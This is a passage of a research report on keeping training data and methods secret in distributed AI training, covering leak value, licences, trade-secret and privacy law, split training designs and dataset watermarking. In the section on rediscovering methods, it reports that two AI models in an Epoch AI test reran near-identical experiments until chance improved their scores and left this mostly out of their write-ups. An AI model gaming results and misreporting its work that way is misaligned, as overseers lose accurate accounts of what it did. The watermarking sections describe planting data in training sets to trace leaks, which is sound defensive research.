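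A rival building small, cheap models may therefore have the most to gain relative to its budget. Frontier recipes can still be valuable, because a method that cuts the cost of training by a third can save tens of millions of dollars even when compute explains nearly all the difference between two models. The study ended in March 2025 and left out reasoning models, which make heavy use of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how much the prompts, environments and scoring code of a current reinforcement learning run are worth.

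### How hard it is to rediscover a method

A secret loses its value once rivals can discover it themselves, and AI systems might make that much faster. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results of a test of this that Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a training method that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's human-designed method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

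GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. The other model, Claude Fable 5, produced no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups contained little or no mention of this.

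This is some evidence that a secret can last for a while even when a rival has capable AI and thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. But the evidence covers only one method and two models, and a company's research team would have its own ideas and probably a larger budget.

Other experiments suggest that how long a secret lasts depends on the kind of method. Prime Intellect ran AI agents without internet access on a research task and found that the successful ingredients all resembled published ones, so a secret that recombines familiar ideas may not last long. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 did better on a very small problem, improving on the best known recipe for quickly training a network to classify small images. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, mostly made minor changes to an earlier recipe, such as shortening its training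 schedule.

Epoch AI's test also shows that knowing a method isn't always enough to reproduce its results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during their training. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model tested, while Fable 5.1 gave up on rebuilding it after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

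A training contributor may be better placed to copy a method than someone who has only read a paper, because the client contains a working implementation. In a run like INTELLECT-2, the client would also include the unit tests and scoring code. A rival could run that software, confirm that it reproduces the expected behaviour, and change one part at a time. The leak would then save the rival work in implementing the method as well as in discovering it. It wouldn't include the experiments that led to the method, which a rival might need to adapt it.

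### What developers publish and withhold

Developers of proprietary models often keep even basic facts secret. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety. Mertens and colleagues had so little information about large proprietary models that they relied on an outside website's estimates for 16 of them. Their main conclusions held when they left those models out.

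When a company releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can inspect the architecture, but the company can keep the training text private. Mertens and colleagues looked in model descriptions and papers for token counts and found that most developers didn't report separate counts for pretraining and fine-tuning. A contributor to a run with hidden weights may instead have access to the training text but not the finished model.

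A published training cost can also leave out most of the research behind a recipe. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the same hardware can serve many projects, but they show why R, the research a rival skips, could be larger than the saving on any single run.

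Developers also publish valuable methods, which competitors can use without a leak. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how the optimizer Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Muon cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 21% reduction, or a speedup of about 1.26 times.

### Are secrets worth more than weights?

Someone who steals a model's weights can immediately run the model, fine-tune it or sell access to it, without doing any research. Someone who steals a method must train a model with it before it is useful, but they can reuse it for later and larger models. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone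 who had obtained that method before its publication could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

The report doesn't rank insights above weights in general. An insight's value depends on whether the thief has the compute, data and skilled people to use it, although a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them. A company might reasonably aim for the fourth of the report's five security levels for its weights and only the second for its insights. The report is a better guide to how insights leak than to how much they are worth, because it doesn't try to measure the damage from the theft of a particular insight, and it draws partly on 20 experts, most of them security specialists and only one with expertise in AI research.

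The report explains why secrets are harder to contain than weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers and off its employees' laptops. Methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some of the most important are short enough to explain in a conversation. The report's main recommendation is to divide information so that few people or machines have all of it. Secrets are harder to protect in a distributed run than in a company's own office, because the owner sends working code and perhaps training text to machines it doesn't control.

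### The case that leaks matter little

Rivals have easier ways to learn a recipe than joining a training run. An employee who changes jobs can tell the new employer which experiments failed and why the team chose its settings, neither of which a contributor normally sees. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated such human routes as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. Methods also spread through papers and open models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field made compute 7.5 times as effective between the earliest and latest models in their study, far more than a single secret that made it 1.5 times as effective.

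Having a developer's private knowledge also doesn't guarantee good results. After accounting for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that gap probably reflects different purposes, since a model specialized for one task may do poorly on a general test. But teams with access to much of the same private knowledge still produced very uneven models, and a rival with a copied settings file should expect at least as much difficulty.

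These objections are strongest for settings and familiar architectures, and weakest for training text. An employee can remember that a filter worked, but can't memorize 4.4 terabytes of text. Reading a paper about a dataset doesn't give a rival the dataset itself, and a rival can use copied text without understanding why each choice was made. If the text came from a private archive, the rival might not be able to collect it again at any price. A contributor who copies unusual data can therefore do harm that job changes and publications would not have done.

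### How leaks lower the cost of copying a hidden model

Unextractable Protocol Models try to make copying a model almost as expensive as training it. Long and colleagues measure this with what they call the excludability ratio:

E = C(M′) ÷ C(M)

C(M) is the compute the original run used. C(M′) is the compute an attacker needs to produce an equally good model, including any it uses while taking part in the run. E is C(M′) divided by C(M). If E is 0.01, copying the model takes 1% of the compute used in the original run, and hiding the weights has achieved little. If E is 1, the attacker might as well train its own model.

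Their lowest estimate, about 0.6 for repairing mismatched stages, assumes the attacker knows a good deal. In one version of that experiment, the attacker had the architecture and made the repair with text from FineWeb, the public dataset used for the original training. This fits a system whose designers are willing to publish both the architecture and the data source. Keeping them secret might make the attacker's task harder.

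Suppose a rival's own data and methods need f times as much compute as the owner's to reach the same quality, and the same penalty applies when it repairs mismatched weights. Ignoring the compute that the rival spends as a contributor, the ratio would be:

| What the rival has | E if f = 1.5 | E if f = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, its own data and recipe | 1.5 | 3 |
| No weights, the owner's data and recipe | 1 | 1 |
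| Mismatched weights, its own data and recipe | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Mismatched weights, the owner's data and recipe | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the owner's advantage (f) is threefold, leaked data and methods reduce the rival's cost from 3 to 1, even if no weights leak. They then help the rival more than a complete set of mismatched weights, which reduces the cost only to 1.8 (0.6 × 3). The two are equally useful when f is about 1.67. These numbers are illustrative, because the 0.6 comes from one small model and nobody has measured how poorer data would affect the repair.

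The ratio also leaves out the compute the owner uses for research. If an owner uses as much compute on experiments as on the final run, it uses two runs' worth. A rival with the finished recipe can skip the experiments and do only the final run. The rival's E is still 1, but it has used half as much compute as the owner.

Long and colleagues want copying to cost more than a small group of individuals can afford, and a ratio near 1 achieves that for a very large run. But a company that already trains models of the same size can afford it, and can also use the leaked data and methods in its next model. For a run owner with private data, such a company may therefore be a more serious threat than someone trying to collect the weights.

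## Data licences, trade-secret law and privacy law

A company with private training text has legal as well as commercial reasons to control which contributors receive it. Suppose a company in France licenses a million customer-service conversations to train a model, and some of them contain names, phone numbers and addresses. The company could send shards of this data to a cloud provider that has signed a contract, to a contributor whose identity it has checked and who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or to an anonymous contributor who has only downloaded the client. It might be legally allowed to send them only to the cloud provider.

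### What data licences permit

A data licence is a contract, so what it permits depends on its wording. Most forbid the licensee to pass the data on, but they differ in how they treat a business that processes the data on the licensee's behalf.

Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development*, a template for sharing training data, makes an exception for employees, contractors and consultants who need the data for their work and accept confidentiality duties at least as strict as the licensee's. The licensee is liable for what they do with the data. By default, the template also requires the licensee to publish the trained model, so an owner who wants to keep the weights secret would have to negotiate that term away. The *CLARIN RES end-user license +ND +OTHER v2.1*, which covers a text collection held by Kielipankki (the Language Bank of Finland), makes a similar exception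 for subcontractors whose agreements cover both the service and any personal data. They may use the text only to perform the service.

Other licences are stricter. NVIDIA's August 2025 agreement for training datasets allows licensees to use the data only to train their own models internally, and forbids them from making it available to others. DefinedCrowd, which sells AI training data, requires written authorization in its *Data License Agreement* (2022) before the licensee delivers any portion of the data to a third party. A template from ContentX (2026) has the strictest wording, forbidding all access by third parties, "whether directly or indirectly".

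| Licence | Cloud provider under contract | Vetted contributor under a confidentiality agreement | Anonymous contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, if its duties are strict enough | Yes, if it works as the owner's contractor | No |
| Kielipankki | Yes, as a subcontractor | Probably, as a subcontractor | No |
| NVIDIA | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| DefinedCrowd | With written authorization | With written authorization | Only with an authorization that the licensor is unlikely to give |
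| ContentX | Apparently not | No | No |

These answers interpret the wording, and a court might disagree with some of them. An owner could argue that renting a server doesn't make data available to the company that runs it, especially if that company promises not to look at it. The argument is much weaker for a contributor who controls the machine and can copy its memory. DefinedCrowd's licence also has a confidentiality clause that lets contractors see confidential information, which a licensee might cite in its defence.

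A data licensor may distinguish between outside computers. For example, according to PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), the agreement for a widely used set of hospital records prohibits sharing access with third parties, including through a programming interface. Researchers who use a cloud service must check that it keeps no data, doesn't train on it and allows no human review. A large provider can offer those settings in a contract, but a run owner can't confirm any of them on a stranger's computer.

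A data licence can rule out an otherwise eligible contributor because of their location. Under Norstella's *Third party terms*, one supplier of health-insurance claims data forbids storing it outside the United States without the supplier's written consent. The customer's staff may view the data from abroad if it stays in the United States, but a contributor in Canada who downloads a shard is storing it in Canada. ELRA, a European distributor of language data, requires users to negotiate any use by an entity outside their own place of business. The *Government Entity Membership Agreement* of LDC, a similar American organisation, refers to a list of geographical sites and bars members from transmitting LDC's databases unless the agreement explicitly allows it.

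Licences can also require the licensee to destroy its copies of the data when the licence ends. NVIDIA allows 14 days after an ordinary termination and can demand written confirmation, while DefinedCrowd always requires written certification. The owner could collect matching certificates from a cloud provider and a vetted contributor, but it has nobody to ask about an anonymous contributor's copy. Audit rights are less common in these licences. Microsoft suggests an audit clause as an optional addition, and DefinedCrowd's audit clause mainly covers payment records.

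A pipeline owner who sends contributors activations instead of text may still be bound by a data licence's restrictions. ContentX's terms exempt derived data only if nobody could use it to reconstruct the original, even with methods "later developed", so activations that a contributor can invert would not be exempt. A looser definition, which covers models and other outputs, depends on whether a third party could readily reconstruct the data, so an owner might have a better case for exempting compressed weight updates. Licences without such definitions don't settle whether the restrictions cover activations or weight updates.

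Breaching a data licence can disrupt the training run. NVIDIA's agreement ends immediately if the licensee breaches it, and the licensee must then stop using the data. Licensors do sue over the limits they set, and Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes one such case. Fastcase, an American legal-research company, licensed its database to Alexi in 2021 for "internal research purposes" and barred competing uses and redistribution. It alleges that Alexi later used the data to train and run a competing AI product. The dispute is about how Alexi used the data rather than about access by contributors, but an owner with a licence from the same period faces a similar difficulty, because its drafters probably didn't consider distributed training.

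### Copyright in text sent to contributors

A data licence may not cover copyright in the text. NVIDIA's agreement, for example, grants no rights in copyrighted material inside its datasets and makes the licensee responsible for using it lawfully. An owner with such a licence has to rely on an exception in copyright law that covers the contributors' copies as well as its own.

In the United States, reproducing a work and distributing copies to the public are separate rights. Courts ruling on AI training have mainly considered whether a developer's own copying was fair use, a defence that depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. They haven't settled whether the defence also covers sending readable copies to other people's machines. An owner could argue that those copies serve the same training purpose and that a few contractors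 are not "the public". A publisher could answer that an open network gives whole works to anyone who joins, who can then read or resell them. The owner's argument looks strongest when the copies go to a cloud provider and weakest when they go to anonymous contributors.

The number of copies depends on how the run distributes data. If 20 contributors each download every shard, the run creates 20 complete copies outside the owner's control. The pieces add up to only one copy if a server limits each contributor to its assigned 5%.

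An exception in EU law lets people copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Rightsholders can opt out, except where the mining is for scientific research. The exception covers copying and extraction but not making works available to the public. This leaves open whether each contributor to a distributed run has lawful access of its own, and whether an open network counts as the public.

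### What makes a recipe a trade secret

Trade-secret law can protect client code, data mixtures and training schedules, which copyright protects only partly or not at all. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. Under the United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021), information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

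The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has similar requirements. The information must be secret, commercially valuable because it is secret, and protected by "reasonable steps under the circumstances". Information can count as secret if it is not generally known "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a mixture of public datasets could qualify even though anyone can download each one. The American definition also covers compilations.

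Neither text lists the measures an owner must take. Under American law, however, disclosing a trade secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential ends the owner's property right in it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained this in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data that a pesticide manufacturer had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The owner may still find the information useful, but its value as property came from the advantage of having it exclusively.

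The case was about whether the government owed Monsanto compensation, and the Court applied Missouri's trade-secret law, so it doesn't decide what a training company must do. But it shows that an explicit promise of confidentiality can matter. Monsanto could claim compensation only for data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law let companies designate their trade secrets and explicitly guaranteed their protection. Earlier data had no such guarantee, and the Court found that Monsanto couldn't reasonably expect it to stay secret. A cautious run owner would get a promise of confidentiality before sending anything, and would label what the promise covers.

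The cloud provider and the vetted contributor in the French example have both made such promises, so giving them the client shouldn't by itself destroy the secret. The anonymous contributor has made no promise, so under the rule in *Monsanto* the owner would probably lose protection for whatever it sent. The owner could add terms that contributors accept with a click, which can create a contract. But it would struggle to enforce that contract against a person it can't identify, and a court might doubt that an owner who gives secrets to unidentified people has taken reasonable measures to protect them. No court appears to have decided this for a distributed training run.

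Distributing the client as compiled code doesn't give the same legal protection as a confidentiality agreement. Under the United States Code, reverse engineering is not an improper way to obtain a trade secret, but breaching a duty of secrecy is. Under the European Union directive, people may observe, study, take apart or test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty to limit what they learn from it. An anonymous contributor who works out an unusual layer from the compiled code may therefore have done nothing unlawful in either place. A vetted contributor's position would depend on the agreement. If the agreement only forbids sharing files, the contributor could argue that they are still free to study the files and use what they learn.

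A contributor can estimate the data mixture by counting samples, even if it never receives a document that states the mixture. A confidentiality agreement should therefore cover what a contributor infers as well as what it receives. Contributors who see only the current round's data can't disclose a later annealing mixture, so the owner may keep that part secret even if the earlier mixture leaks.

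Training schedules are harder to protect. An owner who stores a schedule unencrypted on a public blockchain has published it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice among common schedules hardly matters, so a standard one may also lack the economic value that trade-secret law requires. The owner would have a better claim to unpublished corrections made during the run and to the experiments behind them.

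The owner can also disclose a supplier's trade secret. DefinedCrowd's licence describes the data as the licensor's trade secret. Under the United States Code, a person who received a trade secret under a duty to protect it and discloses it without consent commits misappropriation. If an American run owner put such data in an open network, the supplier could therefore sue for misappropriation as well as breach of contract.

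### What the GDPR requires for each contributor

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the French company wherever its contributors are. The company is a controller under the GDPR because it decides why and how to process personal data. A contributor that follows the company's instructions and does nothing else with the text would probably be a processor, which is a party that processes personal data on a controller's behalf.

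A controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it needs a contract with each one. The contract must require the processor to follow documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, get permission before involving another processor, delete or return the data afterwards, and allow audits. Large cloud providers offer standard contracts of this kind. A vetted contributor could sign one too, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement lacks several of the required terms.

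The closest official guidance for open networks is about blockchains. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July 2026. Applying them to training is an analogy, since runs such as Covenant-72B use a blockchain for coordination but keep the training text in ordinary storage.

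According to the guidelines, operators whose computers only carry out technical checks might not be controllers, while operators with a decisive influence over the purposes of the processing can be. By the same reasoning, a contributor that copies customer conversations to train its own model becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The French company would still be responsible for sending the data without adequate safeguards.

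The company's duties are very hard to meet when a contributor is anonymous, because the company can't assess the contributor's guarantees and has no practical way to audit them or enforce a contract. The EDPB recognises that contracts can't always govern relationships in a decentralized network, but it doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse. It tells organisations to favour networks in which an authority decides who may join, and not to use a blockchain for personal data if they can't make it secure enough.

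More rules apply when the company sends data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It can send the data to a country whose protections the European Commission has approved, or use another safeguard such as standard contractual clauses, which are approved terms that bind the recipient to European standards. A sender using these clauses must consider whether local law would stop the recipient from complying with them. The EDPB suggests having operators sign such clauses before they join a network. The cloud provider can usually promise to keep data in a chosen region, and the vetted contributor can state where its machines are. An anonymous contributor's internet address suggests a country, but a virtual private network can disguise the real location.

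Some of a company's duties continue after data has left its systems. If the company has to erase a conversation at a customer's request, it must normally tell everyone who received that conversation. It must also report most data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about them. However, it might never find out that an anonymous contributor had kept a copy.

### Whether tokens, activations and updates are personal data

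Converting text to tokens doesn't take it outside the GDPR, because anyone with the vocabulary can convert it back. The EDPB says that encrypted personal data is still personal data, so encryption doesn't take it outside the GDPR either.

It is harder to tell whether activations and weight updates are anonymous, because recovering text from them takes an attack that may fail. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), information is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if nobody relevant could identify the person it relates to by means they are reasonably likely to use. The chance of identification must be insignificant, but it doesn't have to be zero. The guidelines are a draft, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 30 October 2026.

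The EU's Court of Justice accepted in *EDPS v SRB* that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. But the EDPB draft assesses the data a processor handles from the controller's point of view. The French company has the conversations and the model, so it can easily link activations to the customers who wrote the text. On this reading, the activations are personal data for a contributor working on the company's behalf, even if that contributor could never recover the text from them. A contributor running a middle stage of a pipeline would then need the same kind of processor contract as one whose machine receives text.

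A contributor acting independently would be judged by its own means, including help it could buy. The draft gives the example of a business that can't re-identify people itself but could easily hire a specialist who can. It also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, and says that a ban in a contract doesn't count as a ban in law, although it can support technical protections. Dai and colleagues recovered many email addresses from activations, so the chance of identification is hardly insignificant when a run fine-tunes a public model. Nobody has measured that chance for a model trained from scratch.

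If an owner processes personal and anonymous records together, the EDPB draft treats the entire dataset as containing personal data, so personal details in a few conversations can affect how a whole shard is treated. Removing names and phone numbers may not make a conversation anonymous, because an unusual combination of details can still identify someone.

Weight updates aren't automatically anonymous just because they combine many texts. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, published jointly by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) and its counterpart for the EU institutions, warns against assuming that data exchanged between participants is anonymous. The EDPB draft suggests testing combined data by producing it with and without one person's records, then checking whether an observer can learn something about that person only from the version that includes them. Differential privacy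 is based on the same comparison, so a strong differential privacy guarantee would be good evidence that an update is anonymous. Covenant-72B's compressed updates had no such guarantee, but there is no known attack against them either, so if the training text were private, it would be uncertain whether the updates were anonymous.

Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* describes a proposed reform in the EU's Digital Omnibus package that would write elements of *EDPS v SRB* into the definition of personal data. The EDPB opposed the change. The reform could help a contributor who receives activations and has no realistic way to invert them, but it would make little difference for shards of tokenized text, which any contributor can read.

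## Dividing a training run so that contributors see less

Dividing a training run can keep the most valuable material off contributors' machines. A confidentiality agreement may let the owner sue after a leak, but it can't stop a contributor from copying text already on their machine. The table compares several designs with an ordinary data-parallel run. "At home" means on computers that the owner controls, or rents from a provider that may lawfully receive the data.

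| Design | Raw text | Architecture | Mixture | Schedule | Traffic patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data parallelism | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Update sizes and round times visible |
| A private phase at home | Hidden for that phase only | Visible | Hidden for that phase only | Hidden for that phase only | No outside traffic during that phase |
| First and last layers at home | Not sent, but activations may reveal it | Outside layers visible | Contributors can probably estimate it from activations | Settings for outside layers visible | Message sizes and timing visible at every step |
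| Only assigned text, sent to vetted contributors | Each contributor's share visible | Visible | Visible from a sample | Visible | Update sizes and round times visible |
| Marked text | Visible, but the owner may be able to trace a leak | Visible | Visible | Visible | Update sizes and round times visible |
| Attested hardware | Hidden unless someone breaks the protection | Mostly hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Some sizes and timing visible |

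An owner can combine these designs, and can add noise, decoys, secure aggregation or differential privacy to some of them.

### Keeping a phase of training at home

The easiest phase to keep private is a short one at the end. Covenant-72B's annealing phase used 14.2 billion of about 1.1 trillion pretraining tokens. A token takes about the same compute in either phase, so annealing accounted for about 1.3% of the work:

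14.2 billion ÷ 1,100 billion ≈ 0.013

A peer with eight B200 processors handled 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, or about 850 million a day. The team could have run the whole annealing phase on one such machine of its own in about 17 days, without sending any of the blend to contributors. It fine-tuned the chat version offline in much the same way.

The annealing phase seems to have been worth protecting. Lidin and colleagues report that the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects, rose from 62.5% to 67.1% during annealing. Of the other six test scores, four fell and two rose, all slightly. The learning rate also fell quickly in this phase, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the blend.

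Contributors would still see the main phase's text, settings and architecture, as well as its final weights, which they could anneal on their own data mixture. If the owner later released the finished model, a contributor could compare it with the last shared weights and try to estimate the secret mixture. *WARP* did this for small fine-tuned models, but nobody seems to have tried it on a model as large as Covenant-72B.

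If private text makes up 10% of the tokens, the owner needs about 10% of the compute on machines it controls to run the private phase. The owner also has to save that text for late in training, when the model may forget some of what it learned earlier. Covenant-72B's annealing blend included 25% ordinary web text to limit forgetting.

An owner who wants to use private text throughout training could run its own peer during the main phase and train it only on that text. Over Covenant-72B's 6,100 main-phase rounds, one machine could have processed about 72 billion tokens this way. But every other peer would receive the owner's updates, which might reveal the topics of the private text even if nobody could recover the words.

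### Keeping the first and last layers at home

The owner can instead keep the first and last layers of the model on their own machines for the whole run and send contributors only the middle layers. Split learning calls this a U-shaped arrangement. Liu and colleagues describe a related design, CliCooper, in which the data owner delegates training to a chain of partly trusted machines.

Suppose the owner of a model like Covenant-72B keeps eight of its 80 layers and the output matrix. Each layer has about 0.856 billion weights, and the output matrix, with about 262,000 rows of 8,192 numbers, has about 2.15 billion. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights that each token passes through, so the home share is:

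- Home: 8 × 0.856 + 2.15 ≈ 9.0 billion weights
- Whole model: 80 × 0.856 + 2.15 ≈ 70.6 billion weights
- Home share: 9.0 ÷ 70.6 ≈ 13%

The sum leaves out the input embeddings, because looking up a row takes almost no compute. At Covenant-72B's speed, 13% of the run is about 165 days of work for one eight-processor machine, nearly ten times as much as the annealing phase. The owner would need almost two such machines for the whole 91-day run. If they slowed down or failed, every contributor would have to wait.

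The connection is a bigger problem. For each token, the home machines send activations to the middle layers and receive activations back, then send a gradient and receive a gradient back. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number:

- Per token: 4 × 8,192 × 2 = 65,536 bytes
- Whole run: 65,536 × 1.1 trillion ≈ 72 petabytes

That is more than 16,000 times the size of the tokenized text. Spread over 91 days, it averages about 37 gigabits per second in each direction. Compressing it 100-fold, the most that Snewin reports for Pluralis's method, would reduce the total to about 0.7 petabytes and the average to about 370 megabits per second each way, which a good office connection could carry. These figures exclude traffic between the contributors' own stages.

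However, Pluralis's compression probably requires the receiver to know the tokens, which would reveal the text. The 0.7 petabyte figure applies to an owner with private text only if the owner finds a compressor that works equally well without token numbers.

Even without the token numbers, contributors may be able to recover text from the middle activations. Dai and colleagues tested an attack on fine-tuned public models, and it worked at the third of six stages, after about a third of the layers. If the owner kept four layers at each end, contributors would receive activations after only a twentieth of the layers, where the text is probably easier to recover. Keeping 27 layers at the start and four at the end would raise the home share of compute to about 41%, and contributors would still receive activations at the depth where the attack worked. Nobody has shown that the attack works on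 a model trained from scratch, but an owner shouldn't rely on a few home layers to protect confidential text.

The owner can also limit what contributors learn about the layers they don't hold. Pluralis ran separate directories of machines for different stages because a single directory had become a bottleneck. Separate directories also make it harder for a contributor in one stage to look up machines in another.

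### Sending each contributor less text

If outside machines must have readable text, the owner can at least send each one only the text it needs. During Covenant-72B's annealing phase, each peer apparently held all 14.2 billion tokens but trained on about 1.1 billion. A server that split the data into small files and gave each peer only its assigned files would have reduced each peer's copy by more than 90%.

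Random assignment helps only if the server refuses requests for unassigned files and the owner checks identities, so that one person can't collect several shares. Pluralis's system has an authorizer that decides which machines may join a run. To enforce a limit per person, an authorizer would have to check who operates each machine as well as what software it runs.

Owners can also sort the text by sensitivity and send private text only to vetted contributors. If private text makes up 5% of the tokens, those contributors must be able to do at least 5% of the work. None of these limits hides the data mixture, since a small random sample is enough to estimate it.

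### Identifying a leaker from assignment records

If the server sends each sample to only one contributor, its records show who received any private text that later appears on a file-sharing site, so the owner doesn't need to mark the text.

Checks for cheating make this less certain, because a second contributor may repeat the work. Suppose a run has 20 contributors and the server sends every sample to a second contributor chosen at random. If one contributor leaks three samples, the chance that an innocent contributor also received all three is 19 × (1/19)³, or about 0.3%. With ten samples, the chance is negligible. If two contributors combine their files before leaking them, the records will probably identify both.

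The records don't help if everyone downloads the same shard or if the text is also available elsewhere. They also can't show whether a contributor leaked the text or someone broke into their machine.

### Marking each contributor's copy

When several contributors need the same text, the owner can give each a slightly different version. *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024) recommends hiding a unique message in each copy of a training dataset. Two possible wordings in each of five places give 2⁵ = 32 versions, enough for 20 contributors.

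But colluding contributors can compare their copies. If 0 and 1 stand for the two wordings, contributors with the patterns 01101 and 00111 can see that their copies differ in the second and fourth places. If they release a version with the pattern 00101, the owner may accuse an innocent contributor who received that pattern.

Fingerprinting codes use longer patterns to make such mistakes very unlikely. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains them with the example of a film distributor that changes certain scenes in each reviewer's copy. If a group of reviewers leaks the film, the distributor can't generally expect to identify more than one of them, because the group can release one person's copy unchanged.

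*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) tested collusion using marked copies of models rather than datasets. If each mark appeared in only one copy, colluders could find the marks by comparing the models' answers. The researchers therefore put each mark in a random 24% of the copies. With more than 2,048 marks in total, or about 500 per copy, they could almost always identify one of three colluders. A dataset might need a similar number of marks, but the result doesn't show that marks in text would survive editing.

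Leakers can also damage marks without colluding. *NCorr-FP* (2025), a method for marking tables of data, considers attackers who delete rows or columns or change some values. With text, a leaker could release only a few documents or rewrite them.

### Finding marked text in a rival's model

If a rival trains on the stolen text without publishing it, the owner has to look for the marks in the rival's model. *Detecting Dataset Abuse in Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) does this for images by giving each recipient's copy its own trigger word. If a suspect model produces watermarked images when prompted with one of these words, the owner knows whose copy leaked. *From Compression to Accountability* (2026) has a similar aim for distilled datasets, which are small synthetic replacements for larger ones.

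For text, the owner can use a language model to paraphrase documents. At each position, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the paraphraser favours words from one of them. A model that trains on the result becomes slightly more likely to choose the same words. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the marked documents, counts how often its most likely next token is in the favoured half, and compares that count with the counts for many random keys.

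Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, tested this with a model of 1.7 billion weights and training runs of about 10.5 billion tokens. The test couldn't detect marked text that appeared once (about 0.005% of the run), but in models trained from scratch it clearly detected text that appeared 16 times (about 0.08%). Detection was weaker when training continued from an existing model. One of the two keys also gave elevated scores for models that weren't trained on marked text, which could lead to a false accusation.

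The test also needs the model's next-token predictions for the owner's documents, which would be expensive to collect through a commercial interface and may not be available. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, avoid this problem by watermarking text so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often. They detected the watermark from generated text alone, with a false-positive rate below 1%, even when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens.

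A 1% error rate is too high for picking one leaker out of 20 contributors. If the owner tests a separate mark for each contributor, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming the tests are independent. To keep that chance near 1%, each test needs an error rate of about 0.05%.

### Planted documents

Owners can also plant invented facts in training data. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote documents about the "Heritage Pie", a fictional Argentine dish containing pheasant, okra and papaya. They added 1,000 of these documents to 100 million tokens of further training for a model with 7 billion weights. After fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions, the model still gave the planted details in 76.5% of its answers about the pie. An owner could invent a different dish for each contributor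 and ask a suspect model about each one.

A rival might delete the planted documents before training. Cui and colleagues tested filters on three kinds of planted text. A standard filter for repeated passages removed about half of the identical English passages. A filter designed to find marks by looking for unusual patterns of repetition and predictability also exposed random strings of characters. Neither filter removed the invented facts, because each document described them in different words.

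*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) and *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) report similar weaknesses. The first relies on sequences repeated many times, which a duplicate filter can remove. The second varies the copies to avoid accidental removal, but acknowledges that an informed and motivated attacker could still find them.

Colluding contributors may also be able to find invented facts by comparing their documents. In Cui and colleagues' tests on small models, it took up to 256 documents, depending on document length, to make the planted fact reliably detectable. If the owner shuffles the real text, documents about a real dish should be spread among the contributors. A dish that appears in 256 of one contributor's documents and none of another's would look suspicious.

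Paraphrasing is a greater threat to marks that depend on word choice than to marks that depend on facts. A rival who rewrites the leaked text replaces many of the marked words, but a careful paraphrase keeps details such as the pheasant in an Argentine pie. *SemTrace* (2026) applies the same idea to real documents by choosing between alternative facts that the source supports, and it includes paraphrasing in its tests.

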